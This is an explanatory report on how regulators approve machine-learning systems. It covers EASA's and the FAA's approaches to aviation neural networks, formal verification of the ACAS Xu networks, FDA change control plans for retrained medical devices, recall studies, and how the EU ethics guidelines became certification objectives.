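For a fairly small network with a VC dimension of 100,000, a million training images and a risk of 1%, the formula gives 0.55. The bound would still allow a network with no errors in training to be wrong about half the time in service. To bring the gap down to 0.001, the company would need about 1.7 trillion images. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data, and for now lets applicants use a large test set instead.

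### Why flight data do not fit the formula

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that each test image is an independent draw from the conditions the network will meet in service. A camera that takes 30 images per second records 5,400 in a three-minute approach, all showing the same runway in nearly the same light, so 2.65 million images cover only about 490 approaches. If the network tends to succeed or fail on whole approaches, the company has closer to 490 independent samples. With that many, the formula gives the error rate only to within 0.07, 70 times the intended margin. Even the 490 approaches are not fully independent if many lead to the same few airports.

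The test flights also have to represent the conditions of later airline service. Test pilots fly on planned days from chosen airports, while airlines fly all year, and runways, lights and cameras change over time. EASA's other objectives make the mismatch worse, because robustness tests need plenty of fog, snow and other rare conditions. A good test set therefore contains a far larger share of these conditions than an airline would encounter, so the average error over the set does not estimate the error rate in service. The company would have to weight each condition by how often it occurs in service, and it may not know how often the rarest ones occur.

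EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out whether applicants could meet the hardest objectives. The companies Airbus Protect and Numalis carried it out with the French metrology laboratory LNE. In its final report of May 2024, the consortium describes trying methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between aircraft.

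The consortium obtained precise bounds on the generalisation gap for networks of moderate size, but its bounds were inconclusive for deep networks, which developers use for images and speech. Some measures rated models as better when they generalised worse. The consortium also asked what a target such as 95% accuracy means when nobody knows how the other 5% of cases are distributed. The 95% requirement for the stop sign detector has the same weakness.

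The results on data were no more definite. The consortium drew on more than 80 publications and identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods it tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all of them needed an expert to interpret the results. So an applicant can produce the evidence EASA asks for, but two competent assessors might disagree about whether the data set is good enough.

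### Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks

A mathematical proof covers every input in a given range, so it doesn't rely on sampling. The best-known example concerns ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Its designers had stored the correct advice for each situation in lookup tables of about two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks, which take up only a few megabytes, to imitate the tables.

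In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published *Reluplex*, a method for proving properties of these networks. Each network has five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. It scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". One property is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they checked for it. For another property, they found a counterexample, a situation in which a network gives advice that the property rules out.

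The proof uses the fact that each neuron either passes its number on or outputs zero. Fixing which neurons output zero reduces the network to linear equations, so a program can check whether any input breaks the rule. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, too many to check one by one. *Reluplex* made the problem manageable by fixing a neuron's state only when the proof depended on it. Some proofs took minutes and others more than a day.

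Tools have improved a great deal since then. The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard benchmark in the annual competition for verification tools, and the best tools handle them within minutes. The competition has also included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. For a network of that size, however, the property to be proved is very modest, for example that small changes to a few pixels of one photograph do not alter the answer. The MLEAP consortium likewise found that most of the robustness properties that tools could verify were local, meaning they held only around individual inputs. Tools could prove properties over the whole domain only for networks with few inputs.

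Faster tools would not fully solve the runway company's problem, because a verifier also needs a formal statement to prove. The inputs of ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "straight ahead and coming closer" as ranges of numbers. Nobody can specify "every image that contains a runway" that way, and makers of pedestrian detectors have the same problem.

### A draft standard for less critical functions

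EASA's objectives set out what an applicant must show, but the industry is still waiting for a standard that provides an agreed way to show it. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has worked on the subject since 2019, with regulators taking part. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) reports that regulators are expected to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, which would give it much the same position as DO-178C.

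SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) introduces a new unit, the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need. Engineers gather evidence for the constituent as a whole. For the runway finder, it would include the network, the program that crops and brightens each image beforehand, and the program that turns the network's output into a position.

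Existing standards deal separately with the whole system and with its individual pieces of software and hardware. If engineers split a model across two processors, each processor's program could pass its own tests even though the two together no longer behave like the trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can check for this only after putting the pieces back together. The constituent adds a level between the system and its parts where engineers can make that check, and it leaves DO-178C and DO-254 unchanged.

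The first issue will apply only to models that developers train on labelled data and then freeze, and only to functions up to level C. An applicant cannot use it for a function that the hazard analysis places at level A or B, the two highest levels, for which the committee could not agree on guidance. A network that advises the pilot could qualify, but one that lands an airliner by itself in fog could not, because its failure might be catastrophic. The committee also left out human factors and information security, which it is studying in separate reports. An applicant will therefore need other evidence that pilots understand the display and that attackers cannot tamper with the training images.

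The standard is late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of December 31 and a committee meeting on December 7. Supporting information, worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) are due in mid-2027.

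### EASA's proposals in 2026

EASA is turning its concept paper into rules. On November 10, 2025, it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* notes that EASA chose requirements independent of any particular technology instead of adapting existing rules.

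The proposal is not yet binding. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. According to Waller, this phase of EASA's work runs until 2027.

On June 3, 2026, EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with a person supervising remotely or with nobody present. EASA (2026) accepted comments until August 12 and called this the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The basic difficulty remains that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data, as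 EASA (2026) wrote in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September.

Until the rules are final, an applicant in Europe can negotiate a special condition, a set of requirements that a regulator writes when its existing ones are inadequate. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already used its concept paper in this way for applications from several manufacturers. The UK CAA has prepared a general special condition, *Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, on the grounds that the certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover such systems. As with any other certification requirement, an applicant who cannot meet a special condition does not get the approval.

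### The American approach

The FAA started with individual projects instead of general guidance. Under its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, it will use existing certification processes unless they are clearly inadequate, and begin with functions whose failure would do little harm. Like EASA, the FAA distinguishes frozen models from systems that keep learning in service, and its first approvals will be for frozen models.

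Collins Aerospace supplied an early test case, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in an approved issue paper on how this evidence could satisfy the rules. The FAA waived none of the usual requirements. The case shows that a learned component can pass through the existing process at level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage even for ordinary software. It is therefore weak evidence of how the FAA would treat a runway finder at level C.

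Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA also has doubts about the draft standard, ED-324, which it thinks concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry, the FAA said it wants applicants to measure properties such as the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

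The FAA's concern is reasonable, because a company can follow every step of the W and still have a network that fails on wet runways. But measuring the finished model has the problems that MLEAP found. The estimate of expected error is reliable only if the test flights resemble later service, and no tool can yet confirm that a data set is complete. Records of how a company chose and labelled its images are often the best available evidence of completeness, which supports EASA's emphasis on process.

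The two authorities normally recognise much of each other's work under a safety agreement between the United States and the EU. If they do not agree on a method for neural networks, a manufacturer selling the same runway finder in both markets may have to certify it twice.

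## Approving medical software that will be retrained

Aviation regulators currently consider only networks that stay frozen in service. Makers of medical devices want to update theirs more often, because hospitals constantly produce new scans to learn from and also change the conditions in which the software works. In the United States, manufacturers can now get some of these updates approved in advance.

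### A fixed approval in a changing hospital

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a particular design of a medical device. The manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a network can be such a change, even if the manufacturer expects it to improve the device.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. A tube that ends in a lung instead of the stomach can kill the patient, so the software moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. Suppose its network finds 93% of misplaced tubes (its sensitivity) when the FDA authorises it. Hospitals then start using a thinner tube that is fainter on X-rays, and the network finds only 83% of misplaced thin tubes. Once half of all misplaced tubes are thin, the overall sensitivity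 is 88%, although the network's parameters haven't changed.

Engineers call this drift. The manufacturer can leave the network alone and let it miss more tubes, or retrain it and sell a network that the FDA has never examined.

### What IEC 62304 and ISO 14971 require

Two voluntary standards apply to any medical software, and regulators widely accept them as evidence of good practice. One of them, IEC 62304, covers how manufacturers develop and maintain the software. Manufacturers sort software into class A if a failure could not injure anyone, B if it could cause a minor injury, and C if it could cause serious injury or death. Higher classes require more documentation and testing.

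To change released software under IEC 62304, engineers record a request, analyse its effect on the software and connected systems, and approve it. They then repeat the development steps that the change affects and test the result. They must also check whether the change creates a new cause of harm or weakens an existing protection. Because retraining may alter every weight in a network, they have to treat the whole model as new.

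ISO 14971, the risk management standard, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate the risks, and reduce any that exceed limits they set in advance. After the sale, they must keep collecting information and reopen the analysis if a risk is no longer acceptable. This duty matters most for drift, because the change procedure in IEC 62304 starts when somebody reports a problem or proposes a change, and a switch to thinner feeding tubes may prompt neither. ISO 14971 doesn't specify how many misplaced tubes a network may miss, so the manufacturer has to set and justify that limit.

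### The change control plan

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA explained what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA's current version (2025), from August of that year, has the same three parts:

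| Part | Content | For the feeding tube software |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the reason for it | Retrain on new X-rays to find more misplaced tubes |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change | Data sources, test set, pass marks, notice to hospitals |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together | A more sensitive network may raise more false alarms |

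In the December 2024 text, the protocol has four components: managing data, retraining, evaluating performance, and releasing updates. A table links each planned change to the methods that support it, much as traceability links a requirement to its tests. Test images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images, and manufacturers should test each new version against both the original device and the most recent earlier version.

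Comparing each update only with the version before it would allow performance to decline slowly. If an update could lose one percentage point of sensitivity and still pass, five updates could lower the network's sensitivity from 93% to 88%.

The FDA also wants the data to represent the patients who will use the device, including by race, sex, age and severity of disease, and asks how manufacturers will detect worse performance in any group. In 2024 it described this guidance as consistent with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the White House's 2022 set of principles. Manufacturers therefore have to use data to address a general principle, protection from discrimination.

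The FDA will also consider devices that keep learning in service, and it recommends firm limits on what they may change by themselves. A plan may allow different versions for different hospitals, but these are hard to test. A hospital with 25 misplaced tubes a month would need more than three years to collect 1,000 examples.

### Changes outside the plan

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA's hypothetical cases show where it draws the line:

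| Device | Allowed under the plan | Requires a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients | Retraining to reduce false alarms without losing much sensitivity | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
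| Feeding tube software | Higher sensitivity; additional X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

In the ventilator case, the FDA had approved the change the manufacturer made, but the manufacturer could not follow the approved test method. The new method might have been better, but the FDA had not reviewed it. The collapsed-lung detector was as accurate as the feeding tube detector and was trained on the same images, yet it needed a new application because the plan did not include detecting collapsed lungs.

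A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law. Selling it across state lines is then illegal, and the FDA can seek to seize the devices or obtain an injunction. Revising the plan usually requires a new application. The current version of the FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding how to proceed (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

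As long as the manufacturer stays within the plan, however, it does most of the checking itself. It runs the tests, decides whether the new version has passed, and keeps the records. Even when the manufacturer later applies for another change, the FDA does not intend to re-examine the updates already made under the plan. A badly chosen pass mark could therefore let through a series of poor updates.

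The manufacturer must still follow US quality rules. Since February 2, 2026, those rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the otherwise voluntary international standard for device makers' quality systems.

### A plan with numbers

The FDA leaves the numbers in its examples blank. With invented ones, a plan for the feeding tube software could contain these rules:

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Retraining trigger | The network found fewer than 455 of the last 500 misplaced tubes |
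| Sealed test set | 1,000 X-rays with a misplaced tube and 4,000 with a correctly placed one, which the developers cannot see |
| Sensitivity floor | True sensitivity above 90%, which requires finding at least 916 of the 1,000 |
| False alarms | At most 400 of the 4,000 |
| Roll-back | Restore the previous version if the new one finds fewer than 176 of the first 200 misplaced tubes in use |

**The trigger.** Suppose hospitals run the software on 10,000 X-rays a month and 5% of them show a misplaced tube, which gives the manufacturer 500 cases a month to check. A network that still has its original sensitivity of 93% would set off the trigger by chance in about 4% of months, while one whose sensitivity has dropped to 88% would set it off in about 98%.

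This works because a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway, and that reading is used as the correct answer. If radiologists also overlook the faint tubes, or trust the software too much, the measured sensitivity will be too high and the trigger may never go off.

The pass mark is 916 instead of 900 to make it less likely that a version passes by chance. A version with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would find more than 900 tubes about half the time, but it would reach 916 only about 5% of the time. A version with a true sensitivity of 93% would pass about 96% of the time.

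A version could pass on its overall score and still miss many thin tubes. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 misplaced tubes are thin. A version that found 775 of the 800 ordinary tubes and only 141 of the thin ones would pass with 916, yet miss about 30% of the tubes that prompted the retraining. The plan therefore needs a separate minimum score for thin tubes. Because 200 is a small sample, the network would have to find 188 of them, or 94%, to give about the same confidence as the overall test that its true sensitivity exceeds 90%. If the manufacturer sealed the test set before thin tubes came into use, the set contains none, and the test cannot show whether retraining has solved the problem.

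The decision to roll back rests on the first 200 misplaced tubes, which take about twelve days to accumulate at 500 a month. A new version with a sensitivity of 93% would almost never be withdrawn by mistake, and one with 85% would be withdrawn about 86% of the time. But rolling back restores the version that had drifted to 88%, which is below the floor, so the plan should also say when hospitals must switch the software off and have radiologists read X-rays in the usual order. That is possible here because the software only sorts the queue, but it would be much harder for software that controls a treatment.

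### How a test set wears out

Finding 1,000 misplaced tubes takes about 20,000 X-rays, or two months' worth from all the hospitals in the example. Experts have to label the X-rays, which should not come from hospitals that supplied training images. The manufacturer will be tempted to reuse the same test set for every update.

Suppose a retrained network has a true sensitivity of 90% and finds 900 of the 1,000 tubes, so it fails. The developers see the score but never the images. They make a small adjustment that doesn't change the network's true sensitivity but changes the result for ten borderline X-rays, each equally likely to become a hit or a miss. They keep the adjustment if the score rises and undo it otherwise.

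Each attempt adds about 1.2 to the score on average, because the developers keep the lucky results and discard the unlucky ones. After about 13 attempts, the network reaches 916 and passes, but in hospitals it still misses one in ten misplaced tubes. On 1,000 new X-rays, it would find about 900 misplaced tubes and almost certainly fail. Repeating the old test would not reveal this, since the network would score 916 every time.

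Choosing the best of several designs by their test scores has the same effect as deliberate cheating. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about that data, but it does not prescribe a method.

An independent custodian could hold the images and report only "pass" or "fail", so developers cannot follow small changes in the score. The number of attempts would still need a limit. If each attempt gave an inadequate version an independent 5% chance of passing, ten attempts would let one through about 40% of the time. The FDA expects manufacturers to record a failure and abandon the change, unless they find a cause unrelated to the plan. This stops them from simply trying again until they pass.

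### Recalls and missing clinical studies

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. None of the listed devices used generative AI. Radiology accounts for 76% of the list, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

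Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. When the list had 1,247 entries, 96% had used this procedure, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. It often does not require a clinical trial. If the older device has a change control plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before any changes under that plan, unless the FDA has since cleared a later version. Without this rule, a manufacturer could compare a new device with an update that the FDA had never reviewed.

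*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised through November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6%, had been recalled, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. MedTech Dive reports 182 recall events, but one fault can lead to several recalls, so the number of devices is easier to interpret. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

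Early recalls suggest that many faults were present from the start rather than caused by drift. The figure probably exaggerates this, because the newest devices had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. The link with missing validation doesn't prove that a trial would have prevented the recalls, because companies that skip trials may be less careful in other ways.

Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices and also found more recalls where information on clinical studies was missing. This confirmation is only partly independent, because both studies cover FDA-authorised devices and probably share many of them. Ren and Caiani estimated that incorrect use was associated with a recall rate 3.3 times as high, but the plausible range, 0.97 to 10.7, just includes 1, which would mean no effect.

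Recalls also reveal only the faults that somebody notices. If a network gradually misses more misplaced tubes, each miss may look like an ordinary oversight. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review that found that even AI programs with strong clinical data before approval frequently do worse in varied real-world settings. This is a good reason to monitor them, although it shows a gap between trials and practice rather than a decline over time.

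Tinglong Dai, a co-author of the 2025 recall study, is quoted in Optometry Times (2025) proposing either proper human studies before approval or approvals that expire unless evidence shows that the device works. An expiry date would help with drift because the manufacturer would have to produce recent evidence even if it had not changed the device. The US health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew that it could not confirm the study's numbers but remained committed to safe and effective devices.

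The FDA is considering how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. Its August 2026 discussion paper (FDA, 2026) covers, among other topics, how to monitor such devices after approval. The agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers, supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

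### Significant changes in the EU

In the EU, private organisations designated by national governments, called notified bodies, check all but the lowest-risk devices. If a notified body has certified a device's technical documentation individually, the manufacturer needs that body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The body decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. For many other devices, the manufacturer must notify the body of substantial changes to its quality system or product range.

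Some older devices remain on sale under certificates from before the current Medical Device Regulation. They lose this temporary permission if their design or intended purpose changes significantly, so a manufacturer has a reason not to retrain them even when they have drifted.

The EU regulation, as adopted in 2017, has no equivalent of the American change control plan, but the AI Act, which overlaps with it, has its own provision for changes planned in advance. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is trying to bring national approaches closer together. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes much the same three-part plan as the FDA. The IMDRF expects manufacturers to make changes in line with standards such as IEC 62304, but the document is not binding. The IMDRF also acknowledges that some countries may not accept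 such plans and that countries differ on which changes need approval.

The maker of the feeding tube software could therefore send a retrained network to American hospitals as soon as it passed the sealed test. European hospitals might have to keep using a version that misses thin tubes while they wait for a notified body. But an outside assessor might examine the new version before it reached patients there, and could notice that its score came from the thirteenth attempt on the same X-rays.

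## The EU ethics guidelines and their use in aviation

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* are Europe's best-known AI ethics principles. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, published them in April 2019. The guidelines are voluntary, but the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has turned parts of them into objectives for companies that want approval for a neural network.

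### Four principles, seven requirements and a checklist

The expert group began with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a result. It then developed these into seven requirements. For a network that finds the runway in camera images and shows it to the pilot, they could raise concerns like these:

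| Requirement | Possible concern about a runway finder |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Pilots follow the display and stop looking outside |
| Technical robustness and safety | The network fails in fog |
| Privacy and data governance | The system records how each pilot reacts |
| Transparency | Pilots cannot tell when the network is unsure |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The display is harder to read for some pilots than for others |
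| Societal and environmental well-being | Landings in worse weather bring more flights and more noise |
| Accountability | After an accident, the airline and the manufacturer blame each other |

In 2020 the group added the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a set of questions that developers answer about their own systems. One question is whether the developer has procedures to keep users from relying on the system too much. A developer can truthfully answer yes even if its procedures work badly.

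An engineer could get a better answer by moving the runway marker to the wrong place in a flight simulator and counting the pilots who follow it. If 60 pilots are tested and all notice the error, the rule for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of similar pilots would miss it. The test doesn't determine whether 5% is too many, and ALTAI sets no limit.

Another question is whether the developer has a strategy for avoiding unfair bias in the data and the design. The developers of SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians, could have answered yes, but at close range their detector missed the construction worker more than twice as often as pedestrians in general. Although engineers can measure that difference precisely, someone else has to decide whether it is unfair.

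### How far the principles agree

The OECD published its principles a month after the EU guidelines. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) compared both with three other sets from the same period. They found an emerging consensus but called it fragile because the sets have gaps and use different terms. For example, what the EU calls "explicability" corresponds to transparency, explainability and accountability in the OECD text, and is part of a general instruction to be ethical in a set of principles from Beijing.

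*Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE, is more technically detailed. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, treats it as an exception among initiatives that rarely offer technical definitions, but adds that its effect on commercial development was still unknown.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed AI ethics guidelines worldwide in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* and found them converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. The guidelines differed substantially on what these principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to implement them. Human autonomy, the source of the EU's requirement for human oversight, is not among the five.

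### Mittelstadt's objections, applied to aviation

Mittelstadt counted at least 84 initiatives with AI ethics principles and noted that many of the principles resemble those of medical ethics. Doctors have made such principles work, but Mittelstadt argues that they have common aims, professional norms, methods for putting principles into practice, and accountability, which AI developers lack. Aviation has more of these than most industries that use AI.

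Doctors and patients both want the patient to be healthy, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies owe their main duty to shareholders, so ethical decisions involve competing interests. In aviation, the manufacturer, the airline, the pilot and the passenger all want to avoid a crash. But an airline may want to monitor its pilots' heart rates or train them for fewer hours, and the pilots may object to both.

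Medicine's professional norms developed over centuries, often in response to atrocities. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. The aviation industry also learns from its failures, because investigators publish the causes of accidents and regulators change the rules. It has learned much more about crashes this way than about privacy or fairness.

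Mittelstadt's strongest point about methods is that agreement on a principle does not justify the requirements derived from it, so each step of the derivation needs its own justification. Everyone may agree that software for transcribing pilots' radio calls should be fair, yet disagree on whether its error rate may differ between accents by one percentage point or five. Methods such as value-sensitive design involve affected people in development, but they do not reliably show how far the finished product reflects a value. For safety, aviation has DO-178C and the emerging steps of learning assurance. Both depend on first grading how severe a failure would be, and no comparable scale exists for a loss of privacy or dignity.

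Aviation differs from other software fields most in accountability. When Mittelstadt wrote, most software engineers needed no licence, and professional bodies such as the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) could at most expel a member, who could still work. EASA can keep a product out of service by refusing to certify it. Aviation authorities also license pilots and approve the organisations that design aircraft. Mittelstadt similarly recommended licensing developers of high-risk AI systems and setting ethics rules for organisations as well as individuals.

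Aviation therefore largely answers the objections where an ethical requirement is also a safety requirement, but elsewhere they still apply.

Principles may be useful even before anyone has a test for them. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) accept that the industry lacks proven methods, but propose that companies audit each system against their own published principles before releasing it. Such an audit could find violations while there is still time to correct them. The company would still choose the principles and employ the auditors, so outsiders would have little reason to trust a favourable result.

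### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the ACM's code of ethics influences the people who write software. They gave 11 short descriptions of ethical dilemmas at work to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics and used the others as a control group. The instruction had no observable effect on the answers.

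An experiment of this size could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the two groups were equally large and half of the control group chose the ethical answer to a yes-or-no question, the code would have had to raise that share to about 70% for the experiment to detect it reliably on that question. Combining all 11 dilemmas would help, but answers from the same person are not independent.

Mittelstadt cites the experiment as evidence that the code has little effect on day-to-day decisions, which is a stronger conclusion than the design supports. The participants answered hypothetical questions, with no deadline, no manager and nobody who could be hurt. They also had no reason to fear breaking the code, and a meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites suggests that this matters. It found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations made them part of their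 culture and actively enforced them.

### EASA's eight objectives

EASA adapted the EU guidelines to aviation in its March 2024 concept paper on neural networks. The robustness and transparency requirements needed no ethics objectives of their own, because EASA considers them covered by its other objectives, such as those for learning assurance. Parts of accountability are covered in the same way, and the rest is outside its powers. That left eight objectives, ET-01 to ET-08:

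| Objective | What the applicant should do | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ET-01 | Assess the system's ethical trustworthiness | An assessment that takes the seven requirements into account |
| ET-02 | Ensure no risk of over-reliance, emotional attachment, addiction or manipulation | Tests showing that users can still oversee the system |
| ET-03 | Comply with data protection law | A record or a data protection impact assessment |
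| ET-04 | Avoid unfair bias that could harm performance and safety | A policy, guidance or controls that make developers aware of bias |
| ET-05 | Tell users that they are dealing with AI and whether it records personal data | A notice in the manual or the system itself |
| ET-06 | Analyse and reduce harm to the environment and human health | An analysis of energy use, emissions, noise and any resulting growth in traffic |
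| ET-07 | Identify the new skills that users need | A comparison of old and new working practices, followed by training |
| ET-08 | Assess and reduce the risk of de-skilling | A training needs analysis, practice and a skills test |

ET-02 is worded more strictly than any safety target. Regulators accept that even a catastrophic failure has some tiny probability, but ET-02 requires that the system bear "no risk" of creating over-reliance. No finite number of simulator tests can show that the risk is zero. EASA's explanation is easier to apply because it separates acceptable reliance from over-reliance by whether the user can still oversee the system. An engineer can test for that oversight with the misplaced runway marker, provided someone sets a pass mark.

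The evidence for ET-04 is also weak, because EASA expects the company to make its developers aware of unfair bias, which is close to what McNamara and colleagues tried without success. Measured error rates for different groups of users would be better evidence. A company may have to collect much of the necessary data anyway, since EASA asks for representative data under learning assurance and gives the range of users' accents as an example.

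An applicant can also conclude that some questions are irrelevant. If a runway finder has no effect on fairness between people, for example, the applicant only has to record that conclusion. If a system affects jobs or society, the applicant considers the ALTAI questions on those subjects, but another European or national authority would have to assess the answers. An applicant could therefore give a poor answer about jobs without endangering its EASA certificate.

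### De-skilling, from principle to evidence

The EU guidelines place effects on work and skills under societal well-being. Pilots who always land with a runway marker may become worse at finding the runway by eye. To meet ET-08, the company would list the skills pilots need when the marker disappears, such as finding the runway and deciding whether to abandon the approach. It would then plan regular practice without the marker. EASA expects a skills test at the end of the training and stricter measures for systems that take over more of the work.

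Whether the practice is sufficient is a measurable question. Suppose 95% of pilots who have never used the marker pass a simulator test in which they have to land without it. The company wants to show that regular users do at most five percentage points worse. It accepts a 5% risk of missing a drop that large, and wants an 80% chance of success if the users are in fact just as good. With the usual approximation, where z-values of 1.645 and 0.842 represent these two choices, each group needs this many pilots:

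n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² ≈ 235

Tightening the margin from five points to one would require about 5,900 pilots in each group, more than most airlines employ.

The result can be used directly in the safety assessment. If the marker fails once in 1,000 approaches and 5% of pilots then make a dangerous mistake, 5 approaches in 100,000 become dangerous. If de-skilling raises the share of pilots who make the mistake to 10%, that number doubles to 10 in 100,000, the same as if the marker failed twice as often.

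When a company applies for approval, no pilot has years of experience with the marker, so the applicant can offer a training plan but can't yet measure long-term skill loss. That measurement has to wait until the aircraft are in service, and by then there may be few comparable pilots left who have never used the marker.

The safety assessment also omits some of what the EU guidelines are meant to protect. A pilot may pass every skills test and still have a duller job with worse prospects. EASA's objective provides for training but gives the pilot no say in whether the airline introduces the system.

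### What EASA kept and moved in 2025

EASA proposed detailed specifications in NPA 2025-07 in response to the EU's AI Act, and these also cover ethics. David Waller, an EASA representative, described the plans for the ethics objectives in two presentations. The final specifications may be worded differently from the presentations.

The general ethics assessment, ET-01, stays. According to Waller's presentation on the AI roadmap, over-reliance moves from ethics to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Training for new skills and protection against de-skilling appear to move there too. The duty to tell users they are dealing with AI moves to the explainability objectives. These changes should make the topics easier to test, because human factors specialists already run simulator studies and measure workload and errors.

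Waller's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists three ethics objectives that remain besides the general assessment. A system must not create or reinforce unfair bias. A Level 2 system, which takes some decisions itself, must not create attachment, encourage addiction or manipulate its users. It must also have no "socially unacceptable characteristics". Data protection is not on the list, but the law requires it anyway. The environmental analysis is also missing, although the roadmap presentation indicated that EASA planned to keep it, so its place in the proposal is unclear.

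The objective on bias, ET-04, covered unfair bias only "as far as" it could harm performance and safety. Waller's version removes that limit. Suppose software that transcribes pilots' radio calls gets 2% of calls wrong from pilots with common accents and 6% from pilots with rarer ones, while the safety assessment allows 8% because a controller also listens to every call. Under ET-04's 2024 wording, the company could argue that the gap harms neither performance nor safety. Under Waller's wording, it would have to address the gap if it is unfair that some pilots have to repeat themselves three times as often as others.

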